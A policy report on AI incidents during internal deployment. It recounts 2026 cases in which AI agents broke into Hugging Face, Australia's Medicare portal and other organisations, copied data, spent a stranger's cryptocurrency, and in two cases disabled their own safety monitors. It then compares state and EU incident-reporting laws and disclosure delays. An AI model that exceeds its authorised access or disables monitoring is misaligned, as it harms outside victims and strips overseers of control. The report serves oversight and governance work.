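Some harms are missing from the lists because outsiders had no chance to see them happen. This happens most easily in internal deployment, when a developer uses an AI system only inside the company. Outsiders may learn of harm from a public product through customer complaints, newspapers or independent tests. An internal system has no customers to complain publicly, outsiders can't test it, and developers tend to publish their own test results only when they release a model.

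### How internal systems differ from public ones

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect internal deployment to become more common because a system that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to a company used internally than sold, and because keeping it in-house stops competitors from using it. Companies already hold some systems back for long periods. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Voice Engine, its speech generator, for more than a year. An official who tracked voice cloning only through public products would have been more than a year behind.

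Internal systems may differ from public ones in three ways that matter for risk:

- *Capability.* Staff may start using a new system before anyone has tested it thoroughly, and discover what it can do, including harmful things, only along the way.
- *Safeguards.* Companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, even a harmful one. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and a company has less reason to insist on them when no customer will see the result.
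- *Access.* An internal system might be able to read the company's code, use its computing power, or even change the tools that monitor it. Its users could be the whole staff, one team, a few executives or other AI systems. Restricting access to a few people reduces some risks, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice a problem and object.

Stix and colleagues called much of this speculative because companies had published so little. Incidents in 2026 supplied some of the missing evidence, particularly on safeguards. But most of them happened while a company was training or testing a model, not while employees were using it for work. Many people would not call training or testing "deployment", so a rule about internal deployment could miss these incidents if its drafters considered only how employees use models for work.

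### Two breaches, found in different ways

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The break-in happened during a test of the models' hacking ability, with weaker safeguards than usual. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI's staff contacted it. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so outsiders had no reason to know it existed.

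According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), drawing on a talk by OpenAI, reports that they made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI therefore identified its own incident partly through what the victim told it.

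Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A team at the company saw agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how far the problem went.

In the other breach, on 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The non-public material it viewed included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

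Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November. OpenAI found the breach while searching through billions of old training and test runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time.

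OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had searched its old runs because of what had happened at Hugging Face (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). If nobody had noticed the July breach, the June one might have gone unnoticed in OpenAI's logs. The Australian government had not detected the June breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that an investigation would examine why.

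### The cases so far

OpenAI began publishing incidents more regularly in September. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported the first batch on 16 September. A month later the company added four from June, two of which it rated critical. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, noted that the company took months to discover and disclose the critical ones. By then OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents, according to Financiarul's Romanian news report *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. The earliest was from January, and most were from May or June. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* covers two more from October.

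Other developers have had incidents too. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Google had an incident in May and confirmed it in September after a press report. Meta had one in August.

| What happened | When | When the developer knew | When it told those affected or an authority | Who made it public |
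|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | – | – | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Agent incident at Google | May | – | – | The press; Google confirmed it in September |
| OpenAI agent broke into Medicare's statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, 24 September |
| OpenAI model bought something with a stranger's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | – | OpenAI, mid-October |
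| OpenAI model altered an organisation's internal system and copied 147,451 rows of non-public data | June | Months later | – | OpenAI, mid-October |
| OpenAI model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website | June | Months later | – | OpenAI, mid-October |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July, but Hugging Face had already detected it | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July |
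| Agent incident at Meta | August | – | – | – |
| Two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring | 3 and 6 October | – | – | OpenAI, 20 October |

The October cases are closer to hazards than to incidents, because a disabled monitor makes later harm more likely but doesn't cause any itself. A count that included them would therefore not be comparable with a count of break-ins. The October cases are also the clearest examples of internal deployment, since the agents were doing coding work for the company.

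### How long disclosure took

A disclosure lag can start with the incident or its discovery, and it can end when the victim, an authority or the public finds out. A company and its critics can therefore quote different figures for the same case and both be correct. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could say that it went public a day after making the connection, while a critic could count ten days from the first intrusion or about eight weeks from the signs in late May.

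For Medicare, the emails allow a finer division, using Australian dates.

| Period | Length | Who knew | Kind of non-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nobody | Unnoticed, then noticed late |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI | Withheld |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 days | OpenAI and part of the government | Reported privately |

The delay was 97 days, and more than half of it may have passed before OpenAI knew anything. A rule requiring developers to report within, say, three days of discovery would therefore have left most of the delay, though the email would still have come almost four weeks earlier.

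Several other lags were about as long. OpenAI published the cryptocurrency case about 16 weeks after it happened and two to six weeks after finding it. The lag was three to four months for the earliest of Anthropic's three breaches and three to five months for Google's incident.

The October cases became public much sooner, after 17 and 14 days. OpenAI's new reporting process may have helped. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described the September batch as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. According to news reports summarised in one of the Australian emails, the framework's deadlines were six business days for incidents "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. OpenAI published the October cases 12 and ten weekdays after they happened. But the deadlines mean little if OpenAI decides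 when an incident is ready, and the email mentions no limit for a major investigation. The October cases may also have been easier to find, because a human programmer was working with at least one of the agents, so their quick disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI would now find a case like Medicare any sooner.

### Unnoticed, late, private or withheld

These kinds of non-disclosure need different remedies, and a case can move from one to another, as Medicare's did.

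The hospital-bed case shows how a developer could fail to notice a harm. OpenAI had another AI model grade the agent's answers. According to Financiarul, the grader marked some answers right and others wrong without consistently flagging the unauthorised behaviour. If staff had looked only at the grades, some of the runs would have looked like successes. A developer can't report a harm it hasn't noticed, so the remedy here is better monitoring.

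Harms that a developer notices late have at least left a record. OpenAI found its June cases by searching that record, and Kwon told the inquiry that the company was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. To search this way, a company must keep its logs and devote staff time and computing power to completed runs. A regulator could ask how often a developer searches and how far back, without asking to see the logs.

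When a developer reports a harm privately, the victim can protect itself but others may learn nothing. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners directly. The public therefore knew that other companies were involved but not which ones. That much disclosure may be enough for a single misused account, but it is less satisfactory when the victim is a government agency and citizens have an interest in what happened.

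A harm is withheld when the developer knows about it and tells nobody outside the company, whether in bad faith or merely because it is slow. The effect on the victim is the same either way. OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government website for at least 29 days while the site stayed online and its owner was unaware of the problem. Google's incident might also count as withheld, since Google confirmed it only after a press report, but that depends on when Google discovered it and whether it had already told those affected.

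### Why developers wait

Developers have a good security reason not to publish everything immediately, because a description of a weakness can help an attacker until somebody repairs it. Services Australia did not take the portal offline until 15 September. This risk can justify delaying public disclosure, but it is also a reason to tell the owner quickly.

ITPro reported that OpenAI gave the Australian government a different reason for that part of the delay, saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Early information can be wrong or incomplete. On 28 July, for example, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or large-scale as the Hugging Face breach. That may have been accurate at the time, but anyone reassured by it would have been surprised by the Medicare breach and the two critical cases in October.

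Albanese said that the company had taken "way too long" and that a public mailbox was an unacceptable way to notify a government. OpenAI has since largely conceded the point. It apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon told the inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". He also said that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI had already shown that it could publish unfinished findings when it did so about Hugging Face one day after making the connection, though the victim had gone public by then, which may have made silence less attractive.

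The last reason is confidentiality, which the victim may want as well as the developer. On 18 September a member of an Australian minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was about to announce the breach. Services Australia's head of information security replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A short delay was reasonable because his team was still checking that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. OpenAI's preferences may therefore not explain all of the final fortnight's delay.

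When a company and its victim keep an incident secret, others with a similar weakness get no warning. A warning in August could have helped another country's health agency without naming Australia. After the July breach, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety, and that defenders everywhere need access to AI. His company had used its own open-source models to help stop the agents, so he had some evidence for that view and a commercial interest in it.

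Stix and colleagues point out that a developer may gain by hiding its progress from competitors. This gives companies another motive for not disclosing incidents, though they are unlikely to cite it. To explain the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to reveal that it had an unreleased model with unusual abilities. Nothing in the published timelines shows that concern about competitors delayed the announcement, but the incentive to stay quiet exists whenever an unreleased model causes harm.

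### Before or after deployment?

The Medicare breach is difficult to classify by entity, intent and timing, the three factors in the MIT team's causal taxonomy.

A coder would probably choose "AI" as the entity, because the agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Intent is harder to classify. The taxonomy counts an outcome as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and the agent was looking for data when it broke in, so "intentional" fits the agent. But OpenAI says that its models took actions the company did not intend, which would make the outcome "unintentional" from the company's perspective.

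Timing is the hardest part to classify. The model was in an internal evaluation and had no end users, so under the MIT team's rule the breach counts as "before deployment". That label suggests the developer can still correct the fault before it affects anyone outside, but this breach had already reached a government agency, which later had to shut down a public service. "After deployment" fits no better, because there was no product to recall and no customers to warn.

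A coder could choose "other", but that would group the breach with entries that are merely vague. It would be more useful to record whether the developer had released the system and whether the harm reached anyone outside the company. In the Medicare breach, the system had not been released, but the harm did reach people outside the company. A scam call that uses a voice cloned with a public service involves a released system and harms someone outside the company. When the GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor on 6 October, Astra was already a public product, but no harm reached anyone outside the company.

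In the Medicare and Hugging Face cases, the tests led to the harm. Officials who assume that a model can't hurt the public before its release will focus on the release decision and may ask for more testing beforehand. But more testing of the same kind, in an environment that failed to contain the models, would have created more chances for a breach.

### What the known cases cannot show

OpenAI accounts for most of the rows in the table, but this is poor evidence that its models are the most dangerous. It may have had more incidents, or it may have searched harder and published more. A company with no entries could have excellent controls, or it could not know what its agents are doing. If governments treat a long list as proof of carelessness, they will give other companies a reason not to look for incidents.

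The dates also don't reliably show a trend. Most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's page happened in May or June, perhaps because new models were more capable, because the company was training several research models then, or because the searches covered those months more thoroughly. A review that goes back only to November 2025 will not include anything from the summer before.

Searches also tend to find more of the kinds of incident people already know about. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI improved its monitoring to catch more of the behaviour seen there. That makes sense, but the monitoring could still miss a different kind of harm.

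The known cases are mostly break-ins, which leave traces in somebody else's computers as well as the developer's. Stix and colleagues are most worried about harms that might leave no such traces. One is an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors. Another is a small group that uses a powerful internal system to gain political or economic power. The table includes no case like either of these. If one had happened, it probably still wouldn't appear there, because no outside security team would have received an alert.

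Independent investigators can check a developer's account only within the limits the developer sets. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the signs in late May, the Medicare breach in June and the days when OpenAI found out what its agents had done. Outsiders have to rely much more on what OpenAI has published about these events.

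Even the disclosure lags are biased, because an incident that is still secret has no disclosure date. Suppose a company has ten incidents on the same day. It discloses five of them after 30 days and still hasn't disclosed the other five after 120 days. The known lags average 30 days, but the average for all ten is already at least 75 days and is still rising. Capture–recapture can't correct for this because it relies on public lists. A regulator could get a better figure by asking the company for the dates of every incident it has recorded, published or not, though this would still omit incidents the company never noticed.

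## What must developers report by law, and to whom?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each made rules requiring frontier developers to report some incidents to an authority. California's rules were in force when OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal. Based on the published facts, they did not require OpenAI to tell anyone, because the breach injured nobody and caused far less than the billion dollars of damage that could have made it reportable.

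### Four sets of rules

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how signatories can comply. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has applied since January 2026. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect in January 2027.

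Illinois' governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the bill borrows heavily from the other two states' laws but adds annual independent audits. The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
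|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Frontier developers |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief | The same as New York |
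| Recipient | European AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

The EU penalty comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, since the Code is voluntary. The Illinois deadline is from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the Illinois penalty is from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. All three states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

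California and New York define a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured
- a catastrophic risk leads to harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
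- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The grandmother who wires $8,000 after hearing a cloned voice would not trigger a report, and the voice program probably took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The man who bled after a chatbot's bad advice would not trigger one either, because he was injured by a wrong answer and not by a loss of control. Legislators wrote these laws for catastrophes, so neither omission is a drafting error. But a government that based its risk map on these reports would learn almost nothing about the harms that are common in the incident databases.

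The deadlines also start at different points. New York's can start before a company finishes investigating, because it requires only a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about the start date. Both states let companies amend their reports later. If the Medicare breach had qualified and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, a report would have been due on 15 August under New York's rule and on 27 August under California's. OpenAI did not email Services Australia until 10 September.

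California and New York require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but they set fines for failing to report only for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Even for them the fines are small. A company with $10 billion in revenue risks $1 million for an unreported incident in California, or 0.01% of its revenue, compared with up to $300 million under the EU's AI Act. Late amendments to California's bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

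California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Instead, they will publish anonymised totals once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments, but they may redact trade secrets and security details.

### One incident under four laws

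Suppose a large Californian developer, with staff in New York, Illinois and the EU, is testing an unreleased agent that is supposed to research drug prices. The agent breaks into the prescribing system of a hospital in Nairobi, copies some data and switches off the system's warnings about dangerous drug combinations. A doctor then prescribes ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, who bleeds badly but survives. Three weeks later, the developer discovers the break-in from its logs.

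| What the developer knows | California | New York, and probably Illinois | EU Code, if it covers the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copied data | No report | No report | Possibly a report of a serious cybersecurity breach |
| The agent also switched off the warnings | No report | No report | Possibly the same report |
| A patient bled as a result | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days |

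The developer may never reach the last row. It knows about the break-in but not about the patient, whose case the hospital has recorded as a doctor's mistake. Neither has enough information to recognise a critical safety incident. The warnings are still off and other patients are in danger, but the 24-hour rule doesn't solve this, because in California and New York it applies only once there is a critical safety incident to disclose.

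Even if the developer learned about the patient, it could dispute the classification. Neither statute defines loss of control, and the developer might argue that it could have stopped the agent at any time, or that the doctor caused the injury. The EU's rules could apply earlier because a serious breach may count without an injury. But if the developer tested the agent only in California and never offered it in Europe, it may not have to report to the EU.

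None of the four laws names the hospital or the Kenyan government as a recipient. The 24-hour rule might be read to include them, since the "appropriate" authority depends on the incident, but the developer is the first to decide which authority that is. A better rule would require a developer to notify the owner of any outside system its model has entered, even if no one is known to be hurt. The owner could then check for injuries that the developer cannot see.

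### Internal uses that escape

Regulators need to know about more than incidents. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the European, Californian and New York rules, and a bill in the US Congress, treat AI systems that companies use internally. The paper was written before Illinois passed its law.

On one reading, the EU's AI Act covers most internal deployment. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, and its exemption for scientific research is narrow. A model that helps engineers build the next commercial product should not qualify for the exemption. The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on the model being placed on the market, but a recital treats this condition as met once the developer builds the model into a system and puts that system into service. Regulators have not yet tested these boundaries.

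Kwon and Casper also find that developers owe the EU's regulator a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal system, the regulator mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. This is in tension with their reading of the recital, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the regulator could argue that the detailed report is due at that point. The European Commission should settle the question before a company has to argue it after an incident.

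California and New York explicitly require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Every three months, developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of this risk. A company can propose a different schedule, though in New York the regulator has to agree to it. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes a similar duty in Illinois. In California and New York, companies must also review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines that word. It could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. If twenty engineers use a model all day, that might count as extensive by hours of use but not by number of staff.

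An internal system can also change a great deal between reports. The company decides which changes are large enough to disclose. Suppose it compares each week's model with the previous week's and sets the threshold at a 10% improvement on an internal test. If engineers improve the model by 2% a week, it scores 29% higher after 13 weeks, but no weekly change has reached the threshold. If the company instead compared each version with the last one it disclosed, it would have to disclose the change in the fifth week.

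Officials may also not know whom to ask. The bill in Congress would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but the department might overlook a company that had never released a model. New York partly solves this by making large developers register, and Illinois will require disclosure statements as well. Registration identifies the companies but not the systems they are running.

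Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with weaker safeguards than a public product. The last criterion would help with the 2026 incidents because it could cover a model under test that nobody yet uses "extensively". But a regulator would have to rely on the company's own account for most of this. A limit on the total computing power used to run an internal model would be easier to check, but it could miss a dangerous model that runs only briefly.

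Illinois' audits should help with verification. According to Carahsoft's summary, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer will check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and the developer will publish a summary and a redacted report. An earlier version of California's SB 53 included a similar requirement from 2030, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law does not. However, an auditor who only checks compliance with the developer's framework may report little about a danger that the framework omits.

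### What developers could disclose

A regulator that receives a quarterly summary still has to know what belongs in it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions about internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They give priority to four:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees some?
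- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Charnock and colleagues want answers every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its internal models changes significantly. Their definition of an internal model includes public models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training data or maintaining infrastructure. Otherwise, a developer could release a model and then stop reporting on the riskier work the model does in-house. But a model that is only being tested does none of that sensitive work, so the Medicare agent might fall outside the definition. None of the four priority questions covers how many incidents the company has had. They do mention the value of disclosing recent incidents, and a regulator adopting their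 list should add that question.

Companies reasonably object that competitors could infer their strategy from the share of computing power they use for internal models, and might speed up their own work in response. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can publish rough summaries, delay some details, and give precise figures only to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements.

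The security objection is more serious, because a description of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker, or a model, avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company can usually safely describe training methods that shape a model's behaviour, but should disclose safeguards that catch particular violations only through secure channels. They also argue that secrecy can itself weaken security. David Rein of METR, one of the organisations that analysed the Hugging Face breach, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

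Their reply about reputation is less convincing. They acknowledge that a company might avoid examining its own practices if it had to publish the findings, and they recommend confidential reviews. But a company can fear its regulator as much as the press. They also argue that finding problems early is in the company's interest anyway. This is true of a problem that would otherwise become a scandal, but less obviously true of one that might never come to light.

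Someone also has to check companies' answers. Charnock and colleagues believe companies have little incentive to mislead, because their statements create a written record that regulators can use later. But that record is useful only if contrary evidence emerges, and with internal systems it often won't. Their better example is a METR risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. However, those companies cooperated voluntarily, and a regulator can't count on that after an embarrassing incident.

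### Protection for employees who speak up

When outsiders can't inspect a system, employees may be the only people who can contradict the company's account. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

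This protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw the Nairobi break-in in a log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Late amendments removed contractors from the new protection, which is a significant gap if a company uses outside testers.

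Legal protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 protects disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but does not mention foreign governments, journalists or the victim. A safety employee who warned the hospital directly could therefore have less protection than one who wrote to the attorney general, even though only the hospital could switch its warnings back on.

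New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Illinois' law protects employees and creates confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster. Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the bloc's general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act.

### Learning from incidents or punishing them

A reporting system can help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but it rarely does both well. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to report as little as possible.

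Mandatory reporting works best for serious harm. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. According to the same study, some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. Depending on how they are defined, the terms "loss of control" and "extensive" use could similarly let AI developers avoid reporting some incidents.

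Voluntary reporting suits near misses better, because they are far more numerous and usually known only to the people involved. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, so a rule limited to major harm would have missed nearly all of them. The state AI laws are limited in much the same way, except for their category for deceptive models.

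The usual model for voluntary reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it and removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report. With some exceptions, the US aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish people. This immunity is limited, because it does not make the reported mistake legal. California and New York keep AI incident reports confidential, but neither offers developers immunity for reporting.

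Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar system, even though NASA ran that one too. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since developers compete fiercely and already withhold technical information. Their reports would also be harder to anonymize. Thousands of pilots could have written a report that has no name on it, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unreleased agent might identify its developer to anyone in the industry.

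Near-miss reports are still worth collecting despite these difficulties, which favour gathering them from individuals as well as companies. An engineer could voluntarily tell a body outside the regulator that an agent had nearly escaped a test environment. The company would still have to report actual break-ins, even if it had already told that body about them.

### Reports that stop at the border

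If the developer does report the Nairobi incident to California, state officials may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among the recipients, and officials must consider trade secrets and national security before sharing anything. New York's regulator may, but need not, share reports with "other governmental entities", a broader phrase that might include a foreign ministry.

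California's annual totals will not show other countries which incidents harmed people there. If the state reports that one loss of control injured one person, the Kenyan health ministry will not be able to tell that the person was in Nairobi. Anonymising the report protects the developer's secrets, but it also removes the location, which the ministry most needs.

Even authorities within one country struggle to combine reports. Wei and Heim cite US cybersecurity rules, under which 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. They also mention early efforts, including the OECD's, to standardise how people document AI incidents, but warn that companies may not adopt the standards. A common format would let California and Kenya compare reports, but it would not require either to share them. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a presentation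 for the US standards agency, Thompson still lists as an open question where to share information and hold joint investigations.

Other industries have gone further. Reports of harm from pesticides pass through a network that includes American farm workers, hospitals and state governments, as well as the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The network is complicated because, as with harm from AI, no single participant sees all the harm.

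New York's law contains a simpler mechanism that other governments could adopt. The state may let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own, but they must then send New York a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities. California has a similar option but does not require a copy. A country could likewise require any developer that sells AI services there to send it a copy of every report, filed anywhere, that involves the country's residents or computer systems. The country would not have to rely on other governments' willingness to share reports, and the developer could redact details of its safeguards.

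A developer might leave a small market rather than comply with such a rule, so countries in a region would have more bargaining power if they adopted it together. The rule also produces no report if no authority was already entitled to one. The hospital in Nairobi would still be waiting if the developer knew about the break-in but not about the man who bled.

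## How are the listed risks ranked?

Incident reports show what has already gone wrong, but not which risks officials should work on first. Some of the most serious risks have never happened, so officials have to rely partly on expert opinion. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated the 24 risk subdomains of the MIT taxonomy for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026).

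The ranking comes from a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see the rest of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 163 people were eligible to rate lack of transparency but only 34 to rate environmental harm.

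### What counts as catastrophic

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. The researchers described the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
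| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

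Several panellists applied this scale to the sum of many small losses. One argued that AI scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion in five years. By that reasoning, 12.5 million losses like the grandmother's $8,000 to a cloned voice would be a catastrophe, even though hers alone is negligible. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes catastrophic outcomes as "events", which suggests single occurrences, more like a pandemic. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of mass harm that "could kill millions", although some experts may have been thinking of financial losses rather than deaths.

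The scale also rates a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as equally bad, which equates one death with a loss of $100,000. Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The severity scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, such as a loss of $50 billion. The researchers originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. When one panellist asked where to put losses that fall in the gap, the researchers answered that a sixth level would have made the survey more demanding without much gain in precision. That may be true for most risks, but some of the most plausible totals for fraud fall in this range.

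Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society were better off overall. The scale measures harm without subtracting benefits, so it can give a painful transition the same rating as a disaster.

It is also unclear what the experts were comparing AI with. In a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not only AI. If they would hardly change, AI might just be associated with dangers that existed anyway. During the survey, a panellist had similarly asked whether to rate absolute harm or the difference from a world without AI. The ratings can't settle this because the researchers did not ask for an estimate without AI, which a follow-up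 survey should include.

### What the experts answered

The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were:

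| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Mean chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

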